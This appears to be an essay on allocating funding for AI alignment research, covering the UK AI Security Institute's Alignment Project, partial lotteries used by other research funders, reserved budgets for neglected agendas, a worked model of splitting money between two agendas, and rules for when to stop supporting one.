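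The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute runs with governments, companies and charities, funds alignment research specifically. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute reports receiving more than 800 applications, shortlisting 101 and funding 60, with £27 million available in total. Assessors considered whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it.

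An applicant's earlier visibility can affect that last judgement. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* includes the team's track record in the criterion, and asks for five previous outputs and a link to a profile such as Google Scholar, which displays citation counts. The three projects the institute highlighted came from Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, economists at Yale and MIT, and researchers at Stanford. The institute may have chosen them because readers would recognise the names, so they aren't necessarily typical of the 60.

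The institute's *Our priority research areas* covers some subjects in much more detail than others. The institute attributes this mostly to what its staff and collaborators had already worked on, and it welcomes proposals on other problems. Still, a suitable proposal is easier to write when the funder has already set out the open questions, so the areas described in more detail probably attract more applications.

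*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset covering 18 research directions up to June 2026, concludes that funding and attention rarely align and that one tends to lag the other by years.

### Leaving the last step to chance

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weaker proposals and the funder chooses at random among those of similar merit. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) describes two main designs. Most funders that use lotteries put every proposal above a quality threshold into the draw. The Swiss National Science Foundation instead estimates a range for each proposal's quality. It funds proposals whose whole range is above the funding line, rejects those whose whole range is below it and draws lots among the rest.

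The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery for its small grants since 2022. In *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), it reports that applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 per round, and about 60% of them reached the draw. Thomas, Barnett and Emond compared the scheme with the academy's other grants in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation...* (2025) and found about 500 additional applicants a year. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian heritage rose from 11% to 17%, but their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%, so most of the change in awards came from who applied rather than from the draw.

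The UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) introduced a funding lottery in 2023. Over four rounds, it received about 605 applications and made 110 awards. NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) found smaller gaps between demographic groups than under the previous schemes, but the difference was not statistically significant and was partly due to luck. For example, men's award rate was about 2 percentage points higher than women's, but a more typical draw would have left a gap of about 4. Even a draw among all fundable proposals would have changed little, because a lottery can't correct bias in the scores that determine who enters it.

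A lottery among shortlisted proposals would not help a less popular agenda if all its proposals had been rejected earlier. If the Alignment Project had drawn lots among its 101 shortlisted proposals, each would have had a 59% chance of funding, but the 700 or so rejected earlier would have had none.

### Does a lottery waste expert judgement?

Critics of lotteries argue that funders should choose on scientific quality, and that anything else is arbitrary. Goldberg and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that if a funder knows exactly how review scores relate to quality, some fixed choice is always at least as good as a lottery. The lottery's expected value is an average over the possible selections, so it can't exceed the value of the best one. Their case for randomising applies to funders who can't put probabilities on their reviewers' errors and want to limit the damage if the ranking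 is badly wrong.

Reviewers' scores contain some information even about rejected work. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, compared ways of giving a few extra places to some of the 10,625 papers that ICLR had rejected. Choosing the papers with the highest average scores beat a lottery by 6.6 to 10.7 percentile points in later citations, depending on the number of places. However, this lottery included every rejected paper, whereas funders usually draw among proposals that have passed a quality check. Papers on popular subjects also tend to get more citations, so citations are a poor measure of whether reviewers overlooked a good paper on an unpopular subject.

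Wang also examined the reasoning behind the "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the others would reject, and so could help an agenda with a single well-placed supporter. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer received about as many citations on average as randomly chosen ones. Because the study used reviewers' scores rather than real golden tickets, and compared only average citations, it doesn't rule out that a lone supporter is better at spotting a rare breakthrough.

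The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, compared experts with chance more directly in its *Experiment!* programme, which supported risky ideas in science and engineering. From 2017, a jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round, and the foundation then drew the same number at random from all the proposals the jury considered eligible. Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that 60% of projects in each group led to publications. This suggests that the jury couldn't tell which eligible projects would be more productive, although whether a project published anything is a crude measure of its value.

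A funder can use both methods by following the scores where they differ clearly and drawing lots where they don't. The group chosen by lot may be large. Wang cites an Australian study in which 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have gone unfunded with different reviewers. But a lottery doesn't remove the influence of a single reviewer. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) shows that under existing designs, changing one review by one point can change a proposal's chance of selection by more than 0.3.

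### Money set aside for neglected work

Funders can also reserve part of their budget for unusual proposals, so that these compete only with one another. The *Experiment!* program did this for bold ideas. It received over 5,000 applications and made 183 grants, according to DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025). The program's results show that risky projects can produce publishable work, but not whether the money achieved more than ordinary grants would have.

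The Alignment Project is a looser example because it didn't reserve money for particular agendas. It did invite people who had never considered alignment to apply, and it funded work in fields such as economics, learning theory and cognitive science. The institute announced the grants in February 2026, so it is too early to judge the research. Grantees also can't count on a second round, because a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, according to the institute's page on *The Alignment Project*, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

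A funder that reserves money for neglected agendas has to define neglect, and researchers will have an incentive to describe familiar work as new. The funder should also be free to leave money unspent. Otherwise, it would fund bad proposals in years when it received no good unusual ones.

### Splitting money between two agendas

Suppose a funder has $10 million for two agendas. A has a 60% chance of being sound and B has a 30% chance. A sound agenda that receives *x* million dollars makes √x units of progress, so four times the money brings only twice the progress. An unsound one makes none. If A receives *a* million and B receives *b* million, the expected progress is

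0.6√a + 0.3√b

| Division of the money | Expected progress |
|---|---|
| $10 million to A | 1.90 |
| $5 million to each | 2.01 |
| $8 million to A and $2 million to B | 2.12 |

The best split is proportional to the squares of the two chances, or 4 to 1. Even an equal split beats giving everything to A, the favourite, because A's last few million achieve little.

Without diminishing returns, every dollar should go to A. Start-up costs can also make it best to fund only A. If B needs $2 million for software and training before it makes any progress, the best split produces 1.90, the same as funding A alone. If B needs more than that, the funder should back only A. The other benefits of concentration, such as having more people to check each result, also favour A.

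Other funders' spending matters just as much. If they have already given A $90 million, another $10 million adds only 0.31 units there, compared with 0.95 in B. A small funder should then give everything to B, even though A is twice as likely to be sound.

Splitting is more valuable still if the funder can learn from it. Suppose a $1 million test would reveal for certain whether B is sound. If the funder then divides the remaining $9 million in the best way, expected progress rises to

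0.3 × 3.50 + 0.7 × 1.80 ≈ 2.31

Expected progress is 3.50 if B passes the test, and 1.80 if B fails and A gets the rest of the funding. But if the funder ignores the result and keeps the 4 to 1 split, expected progress is 2.01, less than with no test.

### When should support stop?

An agenda may have few followers because it is poor. How strongly neglect counts against it depends on how many people have examined it. Suppose B had a 30% chance of being sound before anyone considered its popularity, and that informed researchers would pass over a sound agenda half the time and an unsound one 90% of the time. If they have looked at B and passed it over, the chance falls to

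(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 19%

If hardly anyone has looked at an agenda, its small following is no evidence either way, and the chance is still 30%. So a funder should find out whether people rejected the agenda or never heard of it. In the example where A already has $90 million, B is still the better choice unless its chance is below about 10%.

Zollman's simulations gave a reason to keep someone testing an option that looks worse, but not indefinitely. A stopping rule should specify in advance what result would justify more money and when it is due. Time limits are hard to set for slow theoretical work. Suppose a sound agenda has a 30% chance each year of producing a convincing result. A funder that gives up after three years without one will abandon 34% of sound agendas (0.7³), compared with 17% after five years. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy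 AI (2026)* covers projects lasting one to three years, so such an agenda would often need a renewal before it produced a convincing result.

Funders should require a result that an unsound agenda would be unlikely to produce. For example, an interpretability method could be required to beat a simple baseline on a practical task, or a theory to make a prediction about real models that outsiders can check. Citations would be a bad criterion because they depend partly on visibility, and the funding is meant to help agendas that lack it.

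The Alignment Project pays its grantees monthly after they report on milestones, which lets it stop a project that isn't delivering. But a team can meet every milestone on an agenda that produces nothing useful. Researchers kept lowering the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders, and only separate comparisons with simpler methods showed how little that helped. Few people will volunteer to run such comparisons on an agenda with five researchers, so the funder should pay someone outside the agenda to run them.
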